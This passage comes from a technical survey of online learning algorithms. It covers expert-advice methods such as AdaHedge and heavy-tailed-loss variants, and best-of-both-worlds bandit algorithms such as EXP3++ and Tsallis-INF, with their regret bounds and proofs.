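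The two measures of regret differ by at most 2C, so Ito's bound implies the bound of order (ln K)/Delta + C on the clean losses, but the reverse does not hold. In the example where all losses are 0 for C rounds, a learner has no regret on the altered losses in those rounds, which is how regret on the altered losses can depend much less on C.

### Several experts take turns

In the semi-adversarial model of Bilodeau and colleagues, an adversary picks a distribution for the loss vector in each round, perhaps in response to the past, from a set the learner does not know. The best expert can change among K_0 candidates, while every expert outside that group has an expected loss at least Delta higher than the best one's.

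Suppose three experts have expected losses of 0.40, 0.42 and 0.60, and each can drift up or down by a limited amount. If the limit is 0.005, expert 1 is always best and leads by at least 0.01. If the limit is 0.03, either of the first two can be best, and the third trails the best by at least 0.14. If the limit is above 0.1, any of the three can be best and the losses are effectively adversarial.

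The analysis has to show that the other K - K_0 experts fall behind even if no single rival beats them in every round. Suppose the expected losses of experts 1 and 2 are either 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.6 and 0.4, while expert 3 always has 0.7. An equal split between the first two has an expected loss of 0.5 in both cases, so expert 3 falls behind the split by 0.2 per round, and the better of the two experts does at least as well as the split. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a split when the adversary's set of distributions is convex, meaning that the adversary may also choose at random between them.

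The target is the best achievable order, sqrt(T ln K_0) + (ln K)/Delta. For K_0 of 2 or more, Hedge with a rate of g/sqrt(t) achieves a leading term of order

sqrt(T) ((ln K_0)/g + g).

With the usual g = sqrt(ln K), the g term alone contributes sqrt(T ln K), so the bound returns to the worst-case rate. A constant g lowers the leading term to sqrt(T) ln K_0 but raises the other term to (ln K)^2/Delta. Only g = sqrt(ln K_0) gives the right leading term in every case. The proof that decreasing Hedge's regret really grows at the worst-case rate requires more than 10^25 experts at the usual learning rate of 2 sqrt(ln K / t). For realistic numbers of experts, the evidence is a simulation with K_0 = 2, which agrees with the theory.

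The remedy changes the regulariser. Hedge is a case of Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL), a family of algorithms that minimise past loss plus a penalty. Its weights minimise

(sum over k of w_k L_k) - H(w)/eta_t,

where H(w) is the entropy of the weights, which is ln K when they are equal and 0 when one expert has everything. Bilodeau and colleagues replace the entropy with a square root, sqrt(H(w) + c), for a constant c > 0. This is the source of their entropy-based learning rate. The solution still has the form of Hedge, with a rate proportional to

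sqrt((H(w) + c)/t).

The weights and the rate depend on each other, so the learner solves for both together. With both of the method's constants set to 1 and 1,000 experts, the rate starts near 5.6/sqrt(t). It falls to 2.6/sqrt(t) when two experts share all the weight equally and to 2/sqrt(t) when one expert has it all, while the rate of decreasing Hedge stays at 5.3/sqrt(t).

This algorithm, FTRL-CARE, has regret of order sqrt(T ln K_0) + (ln K)^(3/2)/Delta. When K_0 = 1, its regret is worse than that of decreasing Hedge by a factor of sqrt(ln K). Bilodeau and colleagues therefore run both algorithms and use another copy of Hedge to combine them, which gives regret of the optimal order for every K_0.

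### AdaHedge ignores the units

All the fixed rates so far assume losses between 0 and 1. A user whose losses are in dollars has to find the largest possible loss and divide by it before applying the formula. AdaHedge makes this unnecessary, because multiplying all losses by a constant a > 0 and adding a number s_t to every expert's loss in round t does not change its weights.

The proof is by induction over the rounds. Primes mark the quantities for the transformed losses. The induction hypothesis is that D'_(t-1) = a D_(t-1), which is true at the start because both are zero.

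- The new rate is eta' = ln K / D'_(t-1) = eta/a.
- The new totals are L'_k = a L_k + (the sum of the shifts), so eta' L'_k equals eta L_k plus a number that is the same for all experts. That number cancels when the weights are normalised, and the weights are unchanged.
- The learner's loss becomes h'_t = a h_t + s_t.
- The mix loss becomes m'_t = -(a/eta) ln(sum over k of w_k exp(-eta loss_k - eta s_t/a)) = a m_t + s_t.
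- The gap is the difference, so delta'_t = a delta_t, and D'_t = a D_t.

While D is zero, the learner splits its weight among the leaders. The transformation does not change which experts lead. The mix loss then equals the increase in L_best, so it transforms in the same way.

If the losses in the earlier three-round example were 1,000 instead of 1, D after round 1 would be 500 instead of 0.5 and the next rate would be 0.001386 instead of 1.386, but the weights would still be 0.2 and 0.8. Regret would grow by a factor of 1,000. De Rooij and colleagues point out that losses may also be negative, so the user can enter gains without converting them.

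Many other algorithms work without a known range, but their weights may still depend on the units. The invariance is also useful in proofs. If the losses of the experts never differ by more than S in a round, shifting and dividing by S puts them between 0 and 1. Undoing the transformation in the final bound gives

R_T <= 2 sqrt(V_T ln K) + S ((4/3) ln K + 2).

The learner never needs S, but S still appears in the guarantee.

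### When a lower-order term takes over

For losses between 0 and 1, the last term of that bound is a small constant. But some data, such as asset returns, electricity prices and network traffic, have no useful range because rare values are far larger than typical ones. For such data it is better to assume only that, given the past, each expert's squared loss has an expectation of at most theta. This weaker assumption allows arbitrarily large losses.

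Under this assumption, the main term of AdaHedge's bound is of order sqrt(theta T ln K). The other term contains the largest loss that any expert incurs in any round. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* shows how large this can be with a simple distribution. Let each of the KT losses independently equal sqrt(KT) with probability 1/(KT) and 0 otherwise. The expected squared loss is exactly 1. Yet with probability of about 63% at least one of these spikes occurs, so the expected largest loss is about 0.63 sqrt(KT). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds it is about 2,000, while sqrt(T ln K) is 263. The guarantee of earlier range-adaptive algorithms is therefore only

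sqrt(theta T ln K) + sqrt(KT),

up to constants, and the second term grows with K itself instead of its logarithm.

The problem affects the algorithms themselves, not only the proofs. Suppose AdaHedge has ten experts and a learning rate of 1, so that D is 2.3. An expert with 1% of the weight then loses 1,000 while the others lose 0. The learner loses 10, the mix loss is about 0.01, and the gap raises D to 12.3. The rate falls to 0.19 and never rises again, although the outlier came from an expert that the learner had nearly discarded. The 2025 work argues, in a sketch rather than a full proof, that no finer analysis could rescue the existing algorithms, and it shows them failing in experiments.

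A common safeguard against an unknown range shrinks the losses in each round so that none exceeds the largest loss seen before. The learner then always knows the range in advance, but this does not help because the amounts removed can add up to the largest loss of the whole game, which is the term we want to keep out of the regret bound.

The new algorithms keep a separate scale for each expert. If an observation is too large for its expert's scale, the learner leaves it out of the update and raises the scale so that similar observations count in future. Separate scales help because the expected largest loss of a single expert over T rounds is at most sqrt(theta T). The extra factor of sqrt(K) appears only when taking the maximum over all experts.

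There are two such algorithms, and neither requires theta. A version of FTRL has a regret of order sqrt(theta T ln K) on any data that satisfy the assumption. A version of mirror descent has ln(KT) in place of ln K, but in a self-bounded environment its regret is also at most of order

theta ln(KT)/Delta + sqrt(C theta ln(KT)/Delta).

Both algorithms improve greatly on sqrt(KT), at the price of a choice between the best worst-case rate and a fast rate on easy data.

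A related result applies to squared error when the learner averages the experts' numerical predictions. The classical guarantee for exponential weights is proportional to the largest squared error, whose expectation can be of order T if the outcomes are heavy-tailed. If the predictions lie between -Y and Y and the expected squared outcome is at most s, a third algorithm reduces the regret to order (Y^2 + s) ln(KT).

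### Losses with infinite variance

Some heavy-tailed data do not even have a finite variance. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, from October 2026, assumes only that the expectation of |loss|^p is at most theta, for some p above 1 and at most 2. The optimal worst-case regret is then of order

(theta T)^(1/p) (ln K)^(1 - 1/p).

For p = 2 this is the familiar sqrt(theta T ln K), which is 152 for ten experts, 10,000 rounds and theta = 1. For p = 1.5 and the same values, it is 613.

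The lower bound comes from losses that are almost always zero. The best expert never loses anything. Every other expert loses a large amount B with a small probability q, where qB = Delta and qB^p = theta. For p = 1.5, theta = 1 and a gap of 0.1, B is 100 and q is 0.001. A loss immediately rules out an expert, but a zero hardly distinguishes the good expert from the bad ones. Ruling out nine bad experts takes about (ln K)/q = 2,300 rounds, and a learner who follows bad experts in the meantime loses 230 on average. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a regret of smaller order than

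(theta/Delta)^(1/(p-1)) ln K.

With a finite variance the same gap costs only about 23.

The 2025 algorithms still work here, but for p below 2 their regret can exceed the optimal rate by a power of K. They leave a spike out of the update but add its square to the scale. Suppose an expert with a weight of 1/1,000 has a spike of 10,000. The square root of the weighted square is 316, and a scale that large makes later updates far too cautious. For an observation x, the new algorithms instead add min(x^2/M, |x|), where M is the current scale. This term grows with the square of x when x is small but only with its size when x is large, so the same spike adds at most 10 after weighting.

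The next table gives the order of regret for three algorithms on random and worst-case losses. The last column is for a self-bounded environment with C = 0.

| Algorithm | Must know | Worst case | One clearly best expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive FTRL | neither p nor theta | (theta T)^(1/p) (ln K)^(1 - 1/p) | on some data at least T^(2-p), or ln T if p = 2 |
| Adaptive mirror descent | neither p nor theta | (theta T)^(1/p) (ln KT)^(1 - 1/p) | (theta/Delta)^(1/(p-1)) ln(KT) |
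| Hedge with truncation | p and theta | (theta T)^(1/p) (ln K)^(1 - 1/p) | (theta/Delta)^(1/(p-1)) ln K |

The last algorithm is ordinary Hedge with a rate that falls like t^(-1/p), except that the learner ignores any observation larger than the inverse of the rate. It is optimal on both random and worst-case losses, and corruption adds only a term of order (theta C/Delta)^(1/p) (ln K)^(1 - 1/p) to the regret, which is also unavoidable. For p = 2, this is Ito's square-root term. Nobody knows whether the regret must include the extra ln T when the learner doesn't know p and theta.

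### A moving target and heavy-tailed noise together

AdaHedge itself can still work well under heavy-tailed noise if the experts share that noise. *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret under Heavy-Tailed Noise* uses it for online convex optimisation with a moving target, where the learner sees one noisy gradient per round and the noise may have infinite variance.

Frequent restarts help a learner follow a moving target, but each restart also exposes it to the noise again. The best interval between restarts is about T/m rounds, where m is 1 plus the distance the target travels, measured in diameters of the allowed set. The learner does not know m, so it runs one gradient method for each restart interval (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds) and combines them with AdaHedge, giving the methods with the longest intervals the highest starting weights.

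All these methods receive the same gradient, so the range of their losses in a round is at most the diameter times the length of that gradient, however many methods there are. This avoids the factor of sqrt(K). For any fixed p above 1, the regret is optimal up to a constant, even though the learner doesn't know the size of the gradients, the strength of the noise, p, or how far the target moves. The part of the regret due to noise grows like m^(1 - 1/p). For p = 1.5, it doubles when m rises from 1 to 8, whereas in the best bound derived from earlier methods it grows by a factor of 2.8.

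## What can be guaranteed when the learner sees only the loss of its own choice?

A single algorithm can still achieve the best possible order of regret on both adversarial and random losses, using a learning rate that falls like 1/sqrt(t) and does not depend on the data. The guarantees are weaker than with experts, where the learner sees every option's loss. The best possible worst-case regret rises from order sqrt(T ln K) to order sqrt(KT), and on random losses with one clearly best option, regret grows like ln T instead of leveling off. The Bernstein condition is no longer useful.

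### Losses the learner has to estimate

A website that shows each visitor one of ten advertisements can record whether the visitor clicked on that one, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the others. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine. The choices are usually called options or arms instead of experts. In each round the learner draws option i with probability w_i and sees only that option's loss.

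Hedge needs a loss for every option, so the learner has to make up the missing ones. The standard estimate is

est_i = loss_i / w_i if the learner chose option i, and 0 otherwise.

The expectation of the estimate is w_i times loss_i / w_i, which is loss_i, so the estimate is right on average but very noisy. If an option has probability 0.01 and loses 0.5, its estimate is 50 in about one round out of 100 and 0 in the others. The expected square of the estimate is loss_i^2 / w_i, which is 25 here and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0.

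Hedge with these estimates is an algorithm called Exp3. Its regret splits as before into a part of at most (ln K)/eta and the sum of the mixability gaps. For nonnegative losses of any size, the inequality exp(-x) <= 1 - x + x^2/2 limits the gap to

(eta/2) (sum over i of w_i est_i^2).

In expectation, the weight w_i cancels the 1/w_i in the square, so each option contributes at most eta/2, however rarely the learner picks it. The gap can therefore reach eta K/2, compared with eta/8 for experts. With the best fixed rate, the regret bound is sqrt(2KT ln K). For ten options and 10,000 rounds this is 679, versus 107 with full information. No algorithm can guarantee regret of smaller order than sqrt(KT), so Exp3's bound is within a factor of order sqrt(ln K) of the best possible.

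Random losses call for a different calculation. Let Delta_i be the difference between option i's expected loss and the smallest one. Telling option i from the best takes about 1/Delta_i^2 looks. The learner can't stop there, because a bad run may have made it dismiss the best option, and it gets no further evidence about an option it has dropped. To bring the risk of such a mistake down to about 1/T, it needs about (ln T)/Delta_i^2 looks, each of which costs Delta_i. The target is therefore

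sum over i of (ln T)/Delta_i.

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that does well on all problems of this kind can have regret of smaller order. When all expected losses are close to 1/2, the regret must eventually reach about half of this sum. For ten options and a gap of 0.1, that is 45 ln T, or 622 after a million rounds. With full information, AdaHedge's regret stays below 102 for any number of rounds.

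UCB1, the usual algorithm for random losses, always picks the option whose loss could plausibly be the lowest given the data. It reaches this target, but an adversary can make its regret grow in proportion to T. The original Exp3, which explores at a fixed rate, has regret of order sqrt(T) even on random losses.

### Assume randomness and keep checking

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012) asked whether one algorithm could match the best regret on both random and worst-case losses, an aim named after the title of their paper, *The best of both worlds*. They describe a trade-off between attack, which means exploiting random losses quickly, and defence, which means guarding against an adversary that imitates random losses for a while and then changes them.

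The SAO algorithm starts by assuming that the losses are random. With two options, it picks each with probability 1/2 until one looks clearly better. If this takes tau rounds, it then picks the weaker option with probability tau/(2t) in round t. After 1,000 rounds of exploration, for example, it picks the weaker option with probability 5% in round 10,000, and about 3,450 more times in total by round one million.

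After each round, SAO tests whether the data still look random. The better option's lead must stay close to what it was at the end of the exploration. For each option, the average loss the learner saw must also agree with the average of the estimates est_i, since both estimate the same expected loss if the data are random. If any test fails, the learner switches to a version of Exp3 for the rest of the game.

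The tests must be strict enough to limit the damage an adversary can do while passing them, but loose enough that random data pass them despite the few observations of the weaker option. Bubeck and Slivkins show that both are possible. Up to factors of ln K, SAO's regret is of order sqrt(KT) (ln T)^(3/2) on adversarial losses and K (ln T)^2/Delta on random ones, where Delta is the smallest gap. They call the algorithm only a proof of concept.

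### Assume an adversary and explore a little more

Seldin and Slivkins (2014), in *One Practical Algorithm for Both Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits*, took the opposite approach. Their EXP3++ adds to Exp3 a small extra probability of exploring each option. The learner then has two controls, a learning rate that protects it from an adversary and exploration that lets it measure the gaps.

In round t the extra probability of option i is

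min{1/(2K), (1/2) sqrt(ln K / (tK)), xi_i},

where the learner may set xi_i as it likes. The second term in this minimum means that exploration adds at most sqrt(KT ln K) to the regret over the whole game. The worst-case bound is 4 sqrt(KT ln K) for any choice of xi_i, only twice that of Exp3 with a decreasing rate. The learner can therefore use xi_i for random losses without endangering the guarantee.

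The best choice of xi_i would be about 1/(t Delta_i^2), but the learner has to estimate Delta_i. The 2014 regret bound for random losses was of order (ln T)^3/Delta_i per option, plus a constant of order Delta exp(1/Delta^2), which exceeds 10^42 for a gap of 0.1. Seldin and Lugosi (2017), in *An Improved Parametrization and Analysis of the EXP3++ Algorithm*, removed that constant and one factor of ln T by estimating the gaps from the plain average losses instead of est_i. They set xi_i to 256 ln t / (t g_i^2), where g_i is a cautious estimate of the gap. The exploration then adds up to order (ln T)^2/Delta_i^2, because the sum of (ln t)/t over T rounds is about (ln T)^2/2.

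The constants are still enormous. For ten options and a gap of 0.1, the proof that the estimates are accurate applies only after about 26 billion rounds. The change also gave up the 2014 version's (ln T)^3 guarantee, which held when an adversary contaminated some of the data without reducing the gaps by more than half on average.

### What no algorithm can do

Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, showed that no algorithm with regret below SAO's (ln T)^2 on random losses can match SAO's high-probability guarantee on adversarial losses, which is of order sqrt(T) up to logarithmic factors. The result does not rule out regret of order ln T on random losses for algorithms that, like EXP3++, only limit the expected regret on losses fixed in advance.

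Suppose there are two options, where option 1 always loses 1/2 and option 2 loses 1 with probability 5/8. Divide the game into phases, with T^alpha rounds in the first for some alpha below 1 and each later phase three times as long as the one before, which gives about ln T phases. If the algorithm's regret is of order (ln T)^beta for some beta below 2, then in some phase it tries option 2 only about (ln T)^(beta - 1) times. From the start of that phase, the adversary lowers option 2's probability of losing to 3/8.

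With so few looks, the learner misses the change during the phase with probability at least T^(-eps), for any eps > 0 and large enough T. It then loses 1/8 per round to option 2 throughout the phase. Its advantage over option 2 from the earlier phases makes up for at most half of this, because those phases together are less than half as long. So the regret is of order T^alpha with a probability that is small but too large for a high-probability guarantee.

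The average regret can still be zero or negative, because a learner that notices the change may lose less than either option alone. Suppose option 1 loses 1/2 per round, while option 2 loses 5/8 per round for 2,000 rounds and 3/8 for the next 8,000. Option 1 then loses 5,000 in total and option 2 loses 4,250. A learner that switches from option 1 to option 2 after round 3,000 loses 4,125, so its regret is -125. If it never switches, its regret is 750. The average regret is at most zero as long as the learner misses the change at most one time in seven.

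An adversary who reacts to the learner can remove this compensation by making option 2 bad again as soon as the learner has tried it often enough. The expected regret, measured against the option that turned out best in each run, is then of order T^(alpha - eps). This argument does not apply to pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with one option fixed across all runs.

Auer and Chiang also gave a positive result for pseudo-regret, an algorithm called SAPO. Like SAO, it tests for non-random data, but each test is weak and often wrong, so the learner switches to Exp3's high-probability version only after order ln T alarms. For a fixed number of options, SAPO's pseudo-regret is of order ln T on random losses and sqrt(T ln T) on adversarial ones. The algorithm requires T in advance.

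### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, reached both targets without any tests, gap estimates or added exploration, and without knowing T. Their algorithm is Follow-the-Regularized-Leader with the square roots of the weights in place of the entropy. If Lhat_i is the sum of option i's estimates so far, the weights minimise

(sum over i of w_i Lhat_i) - (4/eta_t) (sum over i of sqrt(w_i)), with eta_t = 2/sqrt(t).

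The name refers to Tsallis entropy, a family of regularisers with a power alpha. The square root is the case alpha = 1/2, and Hedge's ordinary entropy is the limit alpha = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w_i = 4 / (eta_t (Lhat_i - x))^2 = t / (Lhat_i - x)^2,

where x is the number that makes the weights add up to one. A few steps of Newton's method find it.

The weights thus fall as the inverse square of an option's deficit, much more slowly than Hedge's exponential weights. For two options with a gap of 0.1, the worse one should trail by about 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and by 100,000 after a million. Tsallis-INF then chooses it with probability 0.8% and 0.01%. These probabilities are close to 1/(t Delta^2), which adds up to about (ln T)/Delta^2 looks over T rounds. With Exp3's decreasing rate of sqrt(ln K / (tK)), the same deficits give 0.3% and about 3 × 10^-26. At the latter probability,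 a learner would almost certainly never try the option again, even if it had dismissed the better option by mistake.

On any losses, Tsallis-INF's pseudo-regret is at most 4 sqrt(KT) + 1. On random losses with a unique best option, it is also at most

(sum over i of (4 ln T + 12)/Delta_i) + 4 ln T + 1/Delta + sqrt(K) + 8,

where the sum leaves out the best option and Delta is the smallest gap. The next table gives both bounds for ten options and a gap of 0.1.

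| Rounds | Tsallis-INF, any losses | Tsallis-INF, random losses | Exp3 with a decreasing rate, any losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,266 | 4,454 | 960 |
| 1,000,000 | 12,650 | 6,130 | 9,597 |
| 100,000,000 | 126,492 | 7,806 | 95,971 |

The bound for random losses becomes the smaller of the two after about 190,000 rounds. With ten options, Exp3 has a lower worst-case bound than Tsallis-INF, because 2 sqrt(ln K) exceeds 4 only when K is at least 55. The benefit of Tsallis-INF is therefore in the random case.

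Zimmert and Seldin improve the constants with less noisy estimates, which subtract 1/2 from the observed loss before dividing by the probability, then add it back. The leading terms become 2 sqrt(KT) and (ln T)/Delta_i, and the second is twice the minimum Lai and Robbins proved. However, the bounds also gain terms of order K ln T.

Audibert and Bubeck had already used the square-root regulariser in 2009 to remove the sqrt(ln K) factor from Exp3's worst-case bound. In a 2019 blog post, *Amazing progress in adversarially robust stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck calls it a total surprise that it also adapts to random data, since nothing in the algorithm refers to such data.

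### The proof

*A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates* (Lee and Orabona, 2025) gives a short version of the argument. It uses the rate 1/sqrt(t), half the one above, so the regulariser is -4 sqrt(t) (sum over i of sqrt(w_i)).

The regret of any FTRL algorithm has a bound with two parts. One comes from the regulariser, which grows as the rate falls. In round t it adds at most

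(4/sqrt(t)) ((sum over i of sqrt(w_i)) - 1).

The other part measures how strongly the weights react to new estimates. For option i, it is proportional to est_i^2 divided by the regulariser's curvature, sqrt(t) w_i^(-3/2). The expected value of est_i^2 is at most 1/w_i, so each option contributes at most order sqrt(w_i)/sqrt(t) in expectation.

The best option is a problem at this point. Its weight is close to 1, so it would add order 1/sqrt(t) in every round and sqrt(T) in total. But the weights don't change if one subtracts the same number from all estimates, and the proof can choose that number. It picks any option j and subtracts loss_j in the rounds in which the learner chooses j. The estimate of option j becomes loss_j (1/w_j - 1), which vanishes as w_j approaches 1. Its contribution is then at most proportional to

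sqrt(w_j) (1 - w_j)^2 <= 1 - w_j,

and 1 - w_j is the total weight of the other options. In the first part, the -1 offsets sqrt(w_j). Adding up the constants gives, for the regret against any fixed option,

regret <= sum over t of (16/sqrt(t)) (sum over i other than j of E[sqrt(w_i)]).

Both guarantees follow from this line. The square roots of K - 1 weights add up to at most sqrt(K - 1), and the sum of 1/sqrt(t) over T rounds is at most 2 sqrt(T), so the regret is at most 32 sqrt((K - 1)T) on any losses.

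If the losses are random, let j be the best option. The pseudo-regret P_T is then also equal to the sum of Delta_i E[w_i] over all rounds and options. As with AdaHedge, the trick is to bound the regret by a fraction of itself. Write P_T = 2 P_T - P_T, use the inequality above for 2 P_T and the exact expression for the P_T that is subtracted. Each option then contributes in each round at most

32 sqrt(w_i)/sqrt(t) - Delta_i w_i <= 256/(t Delta_i),

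because a sqrt(w) - b w is never more than a^2/(4b). Summing 1/t over the rounds gives

P_T <= 256 (sum over i of (1 + ln T)/Delta_i).

The constant 256 is far from the best. For ten options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the bound is about 341,000, while Zimmert and Seldin's is 6,130. Lee and Orabona chose brevity over tight constants. More generally, a regret bound with C in place of 16 gives C^2 in place of 256. Bubeck's post proves in about five lines that C = 10 works for a slightly different regulariser, which adds sqrt(1 - w_i) to each sqrt(w_i).

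The proof needs a unique best option. If two options tie for best, only one of them can be j, and the other has no Delta_i w_i term to offset its square root. Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm still works with ties and that only the proof requires uniqueness.

### Why entropy loses logarithms

With a 1/sqrt(t) schedule, entropy gets the fast rate with experts, where the algorithm is Decreasing Hedge, but not with bandit feedback. With experts, a round's mixability gap is about eta v_t/2, and the variance v_t shrinks as the weights concentrate on the best expert. With bandit feedback, the expected square of the loss estimate contains a factor of 1/w_i, which cancels the shrinking weight w_i.

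For Tsallis entropy with power alpha, the part of the bound that measures the reaction to new estimates is proportional to eta_t w_i^(1 - alpha), and the part due to the falling rate is proportional to w_i^alpha. At alpha = 1/2, both are proportional to sqrt(w_i). At alpha = 1, the first part is a constant times eta_t for every option, even one whose weight is almost zero. Subtracting Delta_i w_i can't offset a term that doesn't shrink with w_i, so the sum over rounds remains of order sqrt(T).

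Lowering the rate to about 1/t, scaled by the gaps, fixes this and gives regret of (ln T)^2/Delta_i. But the learner would have to know the gaps, and its worst-case guarantee would become linear in T. EXP3++ keeps the higher rate and adds exploration, and its regret also grows as (ln T)^2. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether an entropy-based algorithm could do better.

In the worst case, the regret bound for entropy is larger than the bound for square roots by a factor of sqrt(ln K). The entropy bound has one term proportional to ln K, from the initial size of the regulariser, and another proportional to K, from its response to the loss estimates. Balancing them gives sqrt(KT ln K). With square roots, both terms are of order sqrt(K), which gives sqrt(KT). Setting alpha = 0, at the opposite end of the family from entropy, gives the logarithmic regulariser that Wei and Luo used in 2018, whose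 worst-case bound has an extra factor of sqrt(ln T).

### Between random and adversarial

Tsallis-INF's guarantee extends to the self-bounded environments of the previous section. If an adversary alters random losses by a total of C, the pseudo-regret on the altered losses is of order

S + sqrt(C S), where S is the sum over i of (ln T)/Delta_i.

The guarantee also holds when the options' expected losses drift, as long as the differences between them stay fixed. In Zimmert and Seldin's simulations of this case, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, which picks each option with its posterior probability of being the best, had almost linear regret. On purely random losses with averages near 1/2, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and Exp3.

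Zimmert and Seldin could not prove a logarithmic regret bound for Tsallis-INF in two regimes. In the first, the best choice's lead in total loss grows steadily, which is enough for bounded regret with experts. In the second, an adversary contaminates random losses moderately, at a steady rate. Their conference paper, *An Optimal Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits* (2019), had included a guarantee for the second regime, but its analysis was wrong. The 2014 version of EXP3++ has a polylogarithmic guarantee in both regimes.

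### Correlations the learner never sees

Under the Bernstein condition, AdaHedge can exploit experts whose losses are close to the best expert's in almost every round, but a bandit learner cannot, because it sees only one loss per round.

Suppose option 1 loses 1 with probability 0.50 and option 2 loses 1 with probability 0.51. If the two losses are independent, their expected squared difference is 0.5 and the constant in the Massart condition is 50. If option 2 instead loses whenever option 1 does, and also in a further 1% of rounds on average, the expected squared difference is 0.01 and the constant is 1. With full information, AdaHedge's pseudo-regret in the second case is at most 7.5 for any number of rounds.

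A bandit learner cannot distinguish the two versions. Whichever option it picks, the loss it sees has the same distribution in both, given everything it has seen before. It therefore makes each choice with the same probability and has the same pseudo-regret. The Lai and Robbins lower bound, about 50 ln T here (691 after a million rounds), applies to both. Only properties of single options can help, such as a best option that loses very little. For instance, Wei and Luo's bound grows with the best option's total loss instead of with T.

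### Other kinds of feedback and other goals

At first, each new bandit problem required its own regulariser and proof. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a general reduction that turns many algorithms with only a worst-case guarantee into best-of-both-worlds algorithms. For linear bandits, where an option's loss is a linear function of its known features, the reduction gives regret of order ln T on random losses and sqrt(T), up to logarithmic factors, on adversarial ones.

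The learner can also avoid solving for the weights by replacing the regulariser with random noise, which it subtracts from each choice's total before picking the smallest result. Honda, Ito and Tsuchiya showed in 2023 that this reaches both of Tsallis-INF's targets if the noise has a Fréchet distribution with shape 2. The chance that such noise exceeds a large number z falls like 1/z^2. With noise on a scale of sqrt(t), the learner therefore picks a choice whose total is t Delta above the smallest with a probability of about 1/(t Delta^2), the same rate as with the square-root regulariser.

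Feedback often arrives late, for example when a customer buys something days after seeing an advertisement. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) handles such delays with Auer and Chiang's design, which assumes the losses are random and switches when tests fail. On adversarial losses, its regret is of order sqrt(KT ln T) + sqrt(D), where D is the sum of all delays. On random losses, the delay adds only about the average gap times the largest number of losses outstanding at once, up to a factor of ln K. With ten options, a gap of 0.1 and a constant delay of 100 rounds, this product is about 9 regardless of the number of rounds. For adversarial losses, sqrt(D) is 1,000 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing.

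Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, reduce a problem with many learners to one with delays. N learners try to keep the average loss over the whole network low, but each sees only its own loss and talks only to its neighbours. They divide time into blocks and spend each block averaging the estimates from the one before, so that everyone learns the network's average one block late. If rho measures how well connected the network is (its spectral gap), the best worst-case regret is of order

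sqrt((1/sqrt(rho) + K/N) T),

up to logarithms. A version with a mixed regulariser keeps this guarantee and has a regret of order (ln T)^2 on random losses. The best rate for random losses that differ between learners is unknown.

A shop that sees d features of each visitor and then chooses m of its K products to display faces a contextual version of the problem. It sees the loss of every product it displays. *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Li, Aleksić and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithm for this problem whose regret is of order sqrt(T), up to logarithmic factors, on adversarial losses and polylogarithmic on random ones. The algorithm regularizes with Shannon entropy, and its learning rate depends on the entropy of its past choices. Finding the weights usually means solving a problem in K variables, which the paper reduces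 to finding the root of a function of one variable.

All of these methods aim for a low total loss. If the goal is instead to name the best option after n rounds, no learner can be optimal in both worlds. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2026), in *Best of both worlds*, prove this in a paper that dates from 2018 and now has computer-checked proofs of its main results. Against an adversary, picking options uniformly at random is already optimal up to constants in the exponent. If the best option's average reward is Delta above the second best's, the probability of naming the wrong one is at most

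K exp(-3 n Delta^2 / (28 K)).

For ten options and a gap of 0.1, about 49,500 rounds push this below 5%.

On random data, uniform play wastes rounds on options that are clearly bad. With ten options, if the second-best trails by 0.1 and the other eight by 0.5, a learner that drops the bad ones early needs roughly a fifth as many rounds. But an adversary can withhold the best option's rewards until the learner has stopped choosing it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues derive the best error rate on random data for a learner that must also withstand an adversary, and give an algorithm with no tuning parameters that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors.

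## How can the learning rate be tuned in algorithms other than Hedge?

AdaHedge's learning-rate rule works for the whole Follow-the-Regularized-Leader (FTRL) family. The regret bound of an FTRL algorithm has two parts, one that grows with the learning rate and one that grows as the rate falls, and a good rule keeps them equal. AdaHedge does this while assuming that each reduction of the rate adds as much to the bound as it possibly could. A newer rule, stability-penalty matching, uses the amount each reduction actually adds, so more regularisers can be used for bandit problems.

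### Stability and penalty

It is easier to work with the inverse rate, beta_t = 1/eta_t, with beta_0 = 0. Hedge's weights w_t minimise

(sum over k of w_k L_k) - beta_t H(w),

where H is the entropy. If the rate never rises, the regret is at most

D_T + sum over t of (beta_t - beta_(t-1)) H(w_t).

The first part is the stability term, which measures how much each new loss changes the weights and grows with the learning rate. The second is the penalty term, which measures the regret added by lowering the rate.

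Let G be the minimum of the expression above. The mix loss of a round is the increase in G caused by the new losses while beta stays fixed. The mix losses therefore sum to the final value of G, which is at most L_best, plus the total decrease in G from raising beta. Raising beta from beta_(t-1) to beta_t lowers G by at most (beta_t - beta_(t-1)) H(w_t), because the weights w_t were already candidates in the minimization at the old value. The penalty for lowering the learning rate, which means raising beta, is therefore large when the weights are spread out and small when one expert holds nearly all the weight.

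For a general regulariser the bound has the same form, up to constant factors:

R_T <= sum over t of (z_t/beta_t + (beta_t - beta_(t-1)) h_t).

The numbers z_t and h_t depend on the algorithm. For Hedge, h_t is the entropy of the weights, and z_t can be the variance of the losses under the weights, as long as the learning rate is not too high.

AdaHedge replaces each entropy with its largest value, ln K. The penalty term then adds up to beta_T ln K, and AdaHedge keeps it equal to the stability term with the update

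1/eta_(t+1) = 1/eta_t + delta_t/ln K.

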